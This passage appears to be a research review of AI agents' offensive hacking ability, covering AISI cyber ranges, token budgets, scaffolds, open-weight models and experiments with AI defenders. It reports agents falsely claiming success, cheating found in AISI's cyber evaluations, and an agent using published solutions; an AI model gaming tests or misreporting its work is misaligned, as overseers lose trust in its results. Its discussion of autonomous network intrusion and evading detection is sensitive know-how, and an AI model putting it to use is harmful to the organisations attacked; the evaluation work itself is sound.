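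Limits on tokens or time may also explain some of the failures in earlier studies. PentestGPT v2 ran out of tokens before it could attack the last host on GOAD, and Singer and colleagues stopped their agents after 75 minutes. But a larger budget would probably have helped the models of that time less than it helps newer ones. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, compares models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI raised the limit in its tests to 50 million tokens, and Irregular raised the limit in its tests to 1,000 turns. Both groups of models improved, but the newer ones improved more. According to AISI, many earlier models had plateaued quickly because they lost track of their situation, recovered badly from failures and couldn't plan far ahead.

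AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an exploit runs. This makes sense if agents mostly use the extra tokens to retry, because retrying helps only when the agent notices that it has failed.

Larger budgets bring diminishing returns even for the newer models. On AISI's narrow tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took twice as many additional tokens as the last. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI and Irregular therefore suggest measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, but rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs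 that already have no hope of succeeding.

A full run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. That is far less than 20 hours of an expert's time would likely cost. Earlier tests used small budgets partly for convenience, since evaluators have to repeat each run many times over many tasks.

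### AISI's cyber time horizons

To track progress, AISI estimates each model's 80 percent time horizon on its narrow tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any single model only moves that estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but in May AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new trend or an isolated jump.

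One reason is that AISI had run out of long tasks. Only six of its narrow tasks take an expert more than eight hours, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. To estimate a model's 80 percent horizon, evaluators need tasks long enough for the model to start failing. If it almost never fails on the longest ones, the data would look much the same whether its horizon was 15 hours or 150.

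The token cap also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI later estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon of frontier models from about two hours to about 14. Over the previous year, the horizon's doubling rate was about 60 percent higher at the larger budget. The 14-hour estimate is somewhat uncertain because it exceeds the length of AISI's longest task.

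A two-hour horizon at the smaller budget also seems low for models that solve tasks of more than eight hours every time. This is probably because some short tasks are very hard, which may also have lowered METR's 80 percent horizons. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time on AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent.

### Perfect scores on long tasks, failures on the range

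Mythos Preview never failed on the six longest narrow tasks, but with 40 times the budget it failed to complete The Last Ones in 4 of 10 runs. The same gap between isolated tasks and attacks across networks seems to persist in one of the strongest models of spring 2026.

For Mythos Preview, the difference in length might be enough to explain the gap. If AISI ran each of the six tasks five times, as it did in its April tests, thirty successes in a row would still be plausible with a true success rate of 90 percent. The range is about twice as long as these tasks, so a model with that rate would complete the range about 81 percent of the time. In a set of ten runs, it would have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding six times or fewer.

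The same explanation fails for GPT-5.5. It did almost as well on the six tasks but completed only 3 of 10 runs on the range. If its true completion rate were 81 percent, a result that low would occur less than once in a thousand times. Something other than hours of human work must make the range harder.

The gap may exist partly because the range contains harder steps. If an attack required three separate steps as hard as AISI's expert tasks, a model that succeeds at each 71 percent of the time would complete all three in 36 percent of its runs, which is close to GPT-5.5's result. The number three is only illustrative, since AISI hasn't rated the range's steps on this scale. But the example shows that the result could occur without any weakness specific to networks.

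Mythos Preview also seems to have used at least five times as many tokens per hour of expert work on the network as on narrow tasks. It solved narrow tasks of more than eight hours with at most 2.5 million tokens, or about 300,000 per hour of human work. The Last Ones took at least 30 million tokens for 20 hours, or 1.5 million per hour. Irrelevant machines may be part of the reason, since they raised the number of tool calls by at least half in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. However, the 20 hours is only AISI's estimate, and if an expert would really need 40, the ratio would be half as large.

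Irregular's tests of a later model produced similar results, and the scores are again hard to compare. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which Irregular published in September 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of simulated operations, it succeeded 59 percent of the time on average, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first score is more generous because one success in several attempts is enough. Irregular also tested the search for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard and none in the top category, so it did worse on the hardest isolated tasks than on whole operations.

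### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in 2025.

The lag was longer on ranges than on narrow tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on its ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse on the range The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that was seven months older. Two models that are equally good at narrow tasks can therefore perform differently on a network. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

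GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. AISI says such a record can't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't sustain a long attack. Using more tokens didn't get GLM-5.2 past this point, at least within a budget of 100 million. Low prices don't solve the problem either. A full run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19, so an attacker could buy about 70 for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. But none will complete the attack if they all stall in the same place.

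Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, was the first open-weight model reported to have completed The Last Ones. It succeeded in one of ten runs and reached step 17 on average, one step further than Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 was therefore about five months behind in average steps, which fits AISI's range. Its first complete attack came a little over three months after Mythos Preview's, though its success rate was lower.

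Kimi K3 managed this without being especially good at writing exploits. CAISI also tested it on 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on 20 of them on average. The designers of The Last Ones deliberately gave it weaknesses and an attack path, so finishing it evidently doesn't require that level of skill. Kimi K3's one success shows that a model can be well behind on a difficult isolated skill and still complete a chain of easier steps.

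### Model, reasoning, budget and scaffold

AISI can isolate the effect of the budget fairly well because it records how far the same model gets at each token count. One recent model's 80 percent horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. AISI can also compare different models at the same budget, as it did on The Last Ones.

It is much harder to say why the newer models are better. They may have learned more about computer security, had more practice at long tasks, or become better at reasoning before they act. The token count includes reasoning as well as commands and their output, so a curve of steps against tokens doesn't show whether a model succeeded by thinking longer or by trying more things. AISI has suggested that hacking ability may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The two versions of Mythos Preview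 show that results can change without a new model release, but AISI doesn't report what Anthropic changed between them.

Progress is also uneven. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set. A trend in average scores is therefore a poor guide to whether a new model will get past the step where the last one stopped.

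AISI keeps its scaffold simple and similar across models, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves the scaffold's effect unknown. AISI says it can't measure precisely how much the scaffold and the model each contribute. The two effects are hard to separate even in principle, because the model writes the summaries that serve as its memory. A better model will probably keep the right password in its summary more often, so its memory improves even though the scaffold stays the same.

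The results show that a strong enough model can complete a network attack without a menu of high-level tasks or a difficulty score for each path. They don't refute Singer and colleagues or Deng and colleagues, whose systems may well have helped the models of 2025. AISI expects that stronger scaffolds would raise the models' scores, but it hasn't published results for The Last Ones with Incalmo or PentestGPT v2.

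The test results may overstate the models' ability for two reasons. AISI told the agents when they had completed the task, though it gave them no signal of partial progress. In July 2026 AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model can reach a goal without doing what the designers wanted to measure.

### Zero Energy

By the end of 2026 AISI had a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate groups of Windows accounts and machines for corporate, management and research work. Its security is stronger than that of The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a route through it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the range took five months to build, and AISI had predicted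 that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

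| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The time and cost figures are from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, less than AISI allowed on The Last Ones. A stronger model can thus succeed at a harder test with a smaller budget than weaker models had when they failed an easier one. Twelve successes out of 12 would be plausible even if the true success rate were about 80 percent, but that rate would still be better than any published result on The Last Ones.

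The models also formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models work this way on its earlier ranges. Agents with these abilities could have avoided several of the failures of 2025, such as leads that Cochise recorded but never followed up.

However, Zero Energy was an easier test of movement between hosts than AISI intended. A fault in the network's router let the models reach protected internal services and the servers that control accounts without first breaking into the outer hosts. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models in effect started from "assumed compromise". They still had no login credentials and had to find weaknesses to exploit themselves. But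 the fault let them skip the first crossing from one part of the network to another, so the results are stronger evidence that they can break into hardened machines than that they can work through a layered network.

All the completed runs also come from one developer's models. AISI's publications list in late November 2026 had no range results for Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but AISI says it expects to test other companies' models. It also thinks open-weight models could reach comparable ability in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. The next version of Zero Energy will isolate the parts of the network more strictly. Some runs will start outside the network and others inside, so that AISI can measure how well a model gains access separately from what it does once inside.

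## Where long runs break down when model and design are varied

The explanations differ on which part of the work fails and whether a better model or a better design would fix it. Experiments that change one thing at a time, such as who writes the plan or which model does the work, are more useful for answering these questions than comparisons of two agents that differ in every respect, which can't settle either.

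### Who writes the plan

Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, varied the source of the plan. They set two attacks on a test network of Windows domains with no active defender. In scenario 1, the agent starts with an ordinary account on a workstation where an administrator is logged in. It has to obtain credentials, switch to another identity and reach a protected resource. In scenario 2, the agent starts as administrator of a jump server, which staff use to connect to other parts of a network. It has to go through a workstation to reach a domain controller, which manages a domain's accounts, and retrieve a restricted file.

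The agents worked in three modes. In the first, a security expert who had solved the scenarios by hand gave the agent an ordered list of subtasks, each with a success test. In the second, the model wrote its own list from a description of the goal. In the third, the agent had only the goal and what it could see from its foothold, so it had to do its own reconnaissance.

Lohrasbi and colleagues tested six models, though not in every combination, and selected the run that got furthest in each combination tested. Five newer language models then read that run's log, and each voted for the main thing that had held the agent back. The table gives the leading diagnosis for the four models with nearly complete results: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

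| Source of the plan | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Execution in three runs, a tie between execution and planning in one | Planning in two, recovery in one, a tie between the two in one |
| The model | Planning in all four | Execution in three, a tie between execution and planning in one |
| Goal only | Planning in two, recovery in one, a tie between planning and the scaffold in one | Planning in all three with a full set of votes |

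The source of an agent's plan doesn't predict which part of the work will fail. In scenario 1, agents given a human plan mostly struggled to carry it out, while those that had to write their own had trouble with the plan itself. That result alone would suggest that agents have two separate problems, but scenario 2 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Agents with a human plan had trouble with planning and recovery, while agents with their own plan got stuck on execution.

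The expert supplied only the order of the subtasks, which helps explain the reversal. The model still had to work out how to do each one, and in scenario 2 it often relied on credentials or access rights that it had never checked. When agents followed their own plans, they repeatedly got stuck installing the program that would let them control the next host, for example because they chose the wrong file or left placeholders in their commands.

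Across the 23 runs, planning was the sole leading diagnosis in 11, execution in 6 and recovery in 2, with ties in the other 4. This gives some support to Deng and colleagues, who also blamed decisions more often than commands. But the judges seldom described the planning error that Deng and colleagues emphasise, which is misjudging the length of a path. More often, the agent assumed it had something it didn't have. For example, agents repeatedly expected one account's credentials to work for another, and kept changing tools when those credentials failed.

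Few of these agents changed course without an index that rises after repeated failures. Such an index might have pushed some of them to try another route. The judges looked for meaningful adaptation, such as testing a different hypothesis or obtaining a missing prerequisite. In scenario 1, they found none in 5 of 20 judgements with a human plan, 15 of 20 with the model's own plan and 20 of 20 with only the goal. In scenario 2, they found none in all 40 judgements with either kind of plan, and none in 12 of 15 with only the goal. A good list of subtasks evidently doesn't lead an agent to reconsider when a subtask goes wrong.

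A diagnosis in the table doesn't always mean that the run failed. In scenario 1, Opus 4.5 wrote its own plan, failed to extract credentials, switched to guessing passwords and reached the goal, but the judges still named planning as its main difficulty.

These results are more useful for describing difficulties than for explaining them. Because Lohrasbi and colleagues chose the best run in each combination, the counts don't show how often a typical run fails in a given way. No human checked the diagnoses. At least four of the five judges agreed in only 12 of the 23 cases, and many of the logs seem to support more than one reading. The researchers also didn't show that any diagnosed fault had caused the trouble, which would require correcting the fault and rerunning the agent.

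### Trouble with credentials and movement

With the human plan, every agent worked through the same subtasks, so Lohrasbi and colleagues could compare the models' effort at each one. They scored effort using the number of tokens, the number of attempts and the time taken. For each measure, they calculated how many standard deviations a model was above the average for that subtask, counted anything below average as zero, and added the three results. A model that was 1.5 standard deviations above average in tokens, 0.5 above in attempts and faster than average would score 2.

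High scores clustered at subtasks that involved credentials or movement between hosts. They were isolated in scenario 1, but in scenario 2 one model had them at one subtask after another. This pattern fits better with a few hard steps among many easier ones, and it counts against the simplest version of the view that errors multiply, in which every step is about equally risky.

The clustering is weaker evidence than it seems because both scenarios are about lateral movement, so many of the subtasks would involve credentials or movement anyway. The score is also relative, so a subtask that takes every model the same large amount of effort looks easy.

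No agent reached the last three of the ten subtasks in scenario 2, even with the expert's plan. If the subtasks follow the order in which the paper describes them, the agents never ran anything as domain administrator and so never retrieved the file. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model than the other five, didn't complete even the first subtask. For models of late 2025, being given a plan was not enough to complete the attack. Singer and colleagues had seen something similar when they kept Incalmo's high-level tasks but had language models carry them out.

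Information about the targets seems to help more than an outline of the route. Jiang and colleagues tested four models with almost no information, an intermediate amount, and full information. The intermediate amount improved results only modestly over the lowest, whereas full information substantially improved all four models. Liu and colleagues had likewise found that a list of the network's weaknesses helped GPT-5.5, while a map of the network barely helped.

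Part of the difficulty, then, is finding and recognising the next weakness. None of the explanations focuses on this, but the closest is that models were too weak, since a more knowledgeable model needs less help to recognise a flaw. However, full information included the names of public vulnerabilities that the models may have known from training, so the test can't separate the benefit of knowing where to attack from the benefit of seeing a familiar name.

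### Agents that think they have succeeded

In the tests by Lohrasbi and colleagues, the model that planned each action also checked whether it had worked. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rated the explanations for these verdicts from 0 to 1. Explanations of failure scored 0.92 for caution, while explanations of success scored 0.70. Explanations of success also scored lower for how well the evidence supported them, at 0.81 compared with 0.90.

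The ratings cover explanations from 19 successful runs and 18 unsuccessful attempts, all in scenario 1 with the human plan. They don't measure how many verdicts were wrong, but the logs contain clear examples of false success. Some agents took the appearance of a file or the start of a program as proof that they controlled a host, when the program had never reported back to them. The checking or another part of the scaffold was cited as contributing to the difficulty in 72 to 100 percent of the judgements, depending on the scenario and mode.

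Peng and colleagues found the same problem on isolated web exercises. Of the 13 specialised agent systems they compared, 8 reported a flag that didn't exist on at least one exercise. Some had mistaken encoded text for the flag. Others stopped because the scaffold wrongly treated the task as finished. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 didn't eliminate the problem, so Peng and colleagues attribute it to how current agents work rather than to any particular model.

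A false success probably does more damage on a network than in an isolated exercise, where the agent fails only one task. In a longer attack, the agent may base its next ten steps on a foothold that doesn't exist, so in this case errors do multiply. AISI tells agents when they have completed the task, which prevents them from stopping too early but doesn't help them recognise a false success halfway through.

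### Adding parts to the design

If an agent has several separate weaknesses, one response is to add a part for each. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tested five additions:

- a memory shared by the whole system
- messages between its component agents
- a check on whether a tool suits the situation before the agent uses it
- planning that adapts after errors
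- monitoring of events as they happen

One study compared three general models (GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) with three multi-component systems (PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal). The researchers rebuilt AutoAttacker and PenHeal from published descriptions. Most of the targets were deliberately vulnerable single machines, and people stepped in when an agent got stuck.

The number of interventions roughly shows how far these agents were from working alone. In the stage that covered privilege escalation and lateral movement, AutoAttacker needed nine, GPT-4 and PentestGPT five each, Gemini four, Claude three and PenHeal one. On the Active Directory tasks, AutoAttacker needed 20 and Gemini 10, while GPT-4, Claude and PentestGPT needed none. Splitting the work among components gave no consistent advantage, since AutoAttacker and PenHeal, which needed the most and the fewest interventions in the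 first stage, were both built that way.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the five additions significantly improved the systems with several components, particularly on complex tasks with many steps. This suggests that better design can help, at least for models of the GPT-4 generation. It doesn't point to any one cause of the failures, because the additions address memory, commands and planning.

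All six agents failed every task that involved intercepting traffic between two machines. Huang and colleagues attribute this to agents' inability to follow a network in real time and react within a fraction of a second. But the agents also tried methods that the test network's settings made impossible at any speed. So even here, a poor grasp of the situation may have mattered as much as slow reactions.

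A 2026 comparison by Peng and colleagues is much less favourable to elaborate designs. They ran 13 specialised systems and two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, all with the same model, DeepSeek V3.2. With only a simple prompt, the two coding agents scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the specialised systems. Three single-agent designs were among the top six on easy and medium exercises.

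Extra knowledge often made the systems perform worse. Six of them could look up information about attacks in a knowledge base, and three of those improved significantly when the researchers removed it. Cruiser rose from 42 to 57, and LuaN1aoAgent from 83 to 90. Based on the logs, the systems had apparently retrieved material that didn't match the target and been misled by it. The knowledge bases helped consistently only when they held tested exploits for specific known vulnerabilities.

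A larger set of tools didn't help either. One system, CyberStrikeAI, scored about the same with its full set as with a reduced one, because it wrote its own code when a specialised tool was missing. Tools did raise PentestGPT v2's score on web tasks by 14 percentage points, but in that test Deng and colleagues compared a bare command line with prepared tools that came with documentation and fixed formats, so the form of the tools may matter more than their number.

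Design also matters. LuaN1aoAgent scored about twice as high as Cruiser with the same model. Peng and colleagues identify memory as a major reason for such differences, especially whether an agent records important facts, keeps them and uses them in later decisions. Several multi-agent systems did worse because they handled memory badly. On hard exercises, however, dividing the work among agents could save tokens, since each agent read only its own part of the record.

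Agents had trouble with commands even when they had the right idea. In about 57 percent of runs on an exercise with a publicly known vulnerability, the agent correctly identified the vulnerability but failed to produce a working exploit. This supports Singer and colleagues' argument about execution. It also suggests that execution is an obstacle even on a single web application, so it can't by itself explain why networks are harder. Peng and colleagues' exercises all had a single target, and a design that adds nothing there might still help when an agent has to track dozens of hosts.

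One result from cyber ranges suggests a larger benefit. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) describes an earlier system, G-CTR, that builds a graph of possible attacks from what the agent has found. It treats the attack as a game between attacker and defender, computes a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own), and gives the agent a summary of the result. The agent's success rate rose from 20.0 to 42.9 percent, though it still failed more often than it succeeded. Its cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7, and its behaviour varied much less from run to run. The summary presumably shows which routes are most promising as well as which exist, so this result is some of the better support for the view that agents choose paths badly.

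### Newer models on the same networks

The opposite experiment keeps the design simple and changes the model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this on Dante, a practice network with 27 flags, giving each run about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 captured at most 6 flags, with several agents working together. Claude Opus 4.6, the next version, captured 14 both as a single agent and with several. In another run, a team of agents captured 19, but the researchers threw out that result because an agent had found published solutions online.

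On this evidence, the model mattered far more than the number of agents. But these are the best results for each configuration, so luck may account for part of the difference between 6 and 14. The platform didn't let the researchers inspect its hosts or collect their logs, so the scores don't show which part of the work the newer model did better.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports tests of a series of Anthropic models on nine networks of 25 to 50 hosts, which Anthropic had previously used with Incalmo. Each model had five trials per network and worked from a command line with standard security tools instead of Incalmo. At least one model obtained a valuable asset in at least one trial on four of the networks, but no model obtained anything on the other five.

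Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the earlier models on almost every measure for the four networks. It consistently beat Claude Sonnet 4 and was the first to succeed on "Dumbbell", a network of 30 hosts, 15 of them web servers. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the weakest model compared, was only seven months older. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic as saying in a follow-up that Sonnet 4.5 could now succeed on "a minority of the networks" without the special toolkit.

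The best-documented success is on the Equifax network, where the model succeeded in two of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. In Anthropic's side-by-side comparison, the model examined the web server in about two minutes, then recognised and exploited its flaw without looking anything up. Anthropic said in the follow-up that the model could extract all of the simulated personal data, but for the run in the comparison it lists only "2+" of 48 database files.

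This favours the view that stronger models close the gap, since the networks stayed the same and the model was given no new task menu or path-scoring method. It also partly supports Singer and colleagues, because Sonnet 4.5 improved largely by doing for itself what Incalmo's programs had done for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

But Sonnet 4.5 may have improved at exploiting one piece of software rather than at attacking networks in general. The Equifax network's entry point is a well-known 2017 flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications. Dumbbell, the other network on which Sonnet 4.5 made a notable advance, also runs a vulnerable version of Struts. A model that had only learned more about Struts could have improved on both, so these results don't show that Sonnet 4.5 would recognise an equally serious flaw in less well-known software.

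The toolkit still helped more than the newer model did. Between them, the six older models in Anthropic's first report at least partly succeeded on nine of ten networks with Incalmo, while Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about four of nine without it. The two sets of networks may not match exactly. Anthropic also didn't report how Sonnet 4.5 did with Incalmo, so it isn't clear how much the toolkit would have helped a stronger model.

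Anthropic took the five failures as a sign of a "critical gap" in the model's ability to conduct attacks mostly on its own. It expected the gap to shrink quickly, and specialised scaffolds to become less necessary as models improved. AISI's results later in 2026 confirmed that expectation.

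## Whether results on undefended test networks carry over to real ones

Most of the test networks had no defenders, so agents could attack conspicuously without being stopped, fail as often as their budgets allowed, and keep every host they captured. Sceptics doubt that such results reveal much about how agents would perform against real companies. The main evidence against this view comes from agents' attacks on live networks, some with permission and some without.

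### What the tests leave out

In April 2026, after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, AISI wrote that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. However, it concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access to the network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

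In May, AISI said its evidence did not show "how these capabilities will perform against defended enterprise systems", according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In July, AISI said its test networks still lacked such defences.

Other researchers' tests have similar gaps. *AEGIS* (2026), a study of attack planning for large defence exercises, notes that earlier tests of AI penetration-testing tools mostly used single hosts, undivided networks, narrow scopes such as Active Directory, or simulated environments. Its exercise network had 41 computers and five network appliances in four compartments. That is about twice the size of The Last Ones, but a large organisation may have thousands of machines.

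Designers of test networks usually plant the weaknesses themselves, so there is always a route to the goal. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consulting firm Booz Allen, compared planted and genuine flaws. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, all the models scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but nine leading models scored zero on a genuine one in a large software library. Booz Allen's report also says that Anthropic's best models spotted the genuine flaw, and it doesn't explain the contradiction. The zero scores may therefore reflect the scoring rules rather than a complete failure.

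Planted weaknesses make test networks easier to attack than real ones, which may contain no route that an agent has the skill to use. But test networks are also smaller, which makes them harder to attack, because a network of thousands of hosts has many more places where someone could have made a mistake.

In AISI's ranges, the model also starts with access to the network. If an attacker gets into a network half the time, a model that completes 60 percent of its runs on a range would complete 30 percent of attacks that start from outside. This matters less if the attacker already has a stolen password or can trick an employee into giving access.

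RAND, a US research organisation, has called for tests with active defenders because simpler tests are becoming too easy. In an earlier RAND study, people had eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges with help from the leading chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder ones, and the chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, though a person had to deal with processes that hung.

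Sperisen and colleagues conclude that CTF exercises may be approaching saturation, where models solve nearly everything and scores no longer separate them. They expect the same to happen soon with ranges of passive, vulnerable systems. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. Their experiment supports this claim about novices only indirectly, because the researchers ran the agent themselves and the targets were exercises rather than company networks. In one case, a model also saved time by using progress another model had left on the target.

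### How a defender could change a result

On an undefended test network, a failed attempt only uses up tokens, but on a monitored network it may also alert a defender. The agent in the earlier example succeeds on 80 percent of its tries and, with up to three tries per step, finishes 77 percent of its 32-step attacks. If a defender notices one in ten failed tries and ends the attack, the agent finishes only 38 percent, and if the defender notices half of them, it finishes about 2 percent. Monitoring therefore reduces success most for agents that depend on retrying.

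An attack's speed also affects its chance of success on a defended network. On AISI's undefended Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, but their median times were 15.4 and 42.6 hours, respectively. If a defender had a 5 percent chance each hour of discovering the attack and ending it, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would go undiscovered 45 percent of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours only 11 percent.

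A defender can also disrupt an attack after discovering only part of it. Disconnecting one captured host cuts off every machine that the agent could reach only through it, and changing one password may close several routes at once. The agent then has to detect that its record of the network is out of date. Agents may be bad at this, since some in the tests by Lohrasbi and colleagues treated a host as captured when their program had never reported back.

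Decoys could give agents more false beliefs. The irrelevant machines in existing test networks mostly waste an agent's time and tokens, but a defender can also plant a password that opens nothing and triggers an alarm when anyone tries it. The agents that Lohrasbi and colleagues tested often relied on credentials they had never checked, so they would probably have used such a password.

Irregular's SOLVE+ system gives a rough idea of how much difficulty staying hidden adds. For each step, Irregular scores the technical work and staying hidden separately, then combines them into a score that depends mostly on the larger of the two. A step with a technical score of 3.0 scores 3.2 overall if staying hidden scores 1.9, and 3.7 if staying hidden also scores 3.0. By the same formula, if staying hidden scored 6.0, the step would score about 6.0 overall even if the technical work were simple.

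In Irregular's example of an attack by the Russian group APT29, staying hidden added almost nothing to the difficulty of the two hardest steps. By this measure, which reflects difficulty for humans, adding a weak monitor to a test network would change the results little, but a very good monitor could determine them.

### Tests with defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured the effect of a defender by running the same attacks with and without one. Claude Opus 4.6 had 60 minutes to attack two MHBench networks, one with 6 hosts and one with 30. Either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini, ran the defence. The flags taken were nearly the same with either defending model:

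| Defence | Flags taken on the 6-host network | Flags taken on the 30-host network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one host | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with control of every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Protecting one host achieved little because the attacker could usually use another with the same weakness. Protecting every host stopped the attack, but on the 30-host network the defenders did this by making every server unreachable. A real company can rarely do that, because its staff and customers need the servers. The score counted only flags, so it didn't penalize the defenders for blocking everyone's access.

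The defenders also had administrator access and full knowledge of the network, while the attacker had to discover everything. They won mainly by closing weaknesses early rather than by catching intruders. The experiment shows that a defender with complete control can stop a strong model for an hour. It is weaker evidence of how an agent would fare against a security team that has to keep a business running.

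Results were more mixed on two professional training ranges from the company CYBER RANGES, where the defender had a 30-minute head start. On a range that imitates military intelligence targets, the attacker captured all 16 hosts without a defender and none with one. On a company network, an Opus 4.6 defender slowed the attack by a factor of three and cut the number of captured hosts by 45 percent.

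When alias2-mini defended the company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 had. But this didn't reduce the number of hosts lost, because alias2-mini failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 hosts, the same number as with no defender. All the researchers work for or with companies in the field, including CYBER RANGES. Most of the figures come from very few runs.

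In September 2026, Booz Allen published a broader comparison that tested 18 models on a defended Windows network and, separately, on finding software flaws. Each model worked alone, issuing one command at a time. The Next Web reports that only Claude Mythos broke in without credentials and took over the whole domain. With a stolen employee credential, it took administrator control on every attempt. Three other models also took full control of the domain, and four more moved laterally.

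These results suggest that starting with access makes a test much easier for most models, and that scaffolds still mattered in late 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, compared with 80 for Mythos, but it rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen added a scaffold, software that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task.

It is less clear how much the defences mattered. The Next Web describes logs and sensors that recorded the attacks but does not mention anyone responding to them, and there was no undefended version for comparison. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the results, which it released alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks. It says coordinated countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95 percent in its own tests, but nobody has independently verified that figure.

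### Agents and professionals on a university network

Live networks are larger and more disordered than test networks. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared agents with ten professionals on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnetworks, five of them accessible only through the university's private connection. All participants received an account with student access rights.

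The professionals each got $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. Lin and colleagues built an agent system called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model splits the work among other agents, keeps notes, and has a separate component check findings before submitting them. One version used GPT-5 and another used a mix of models. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

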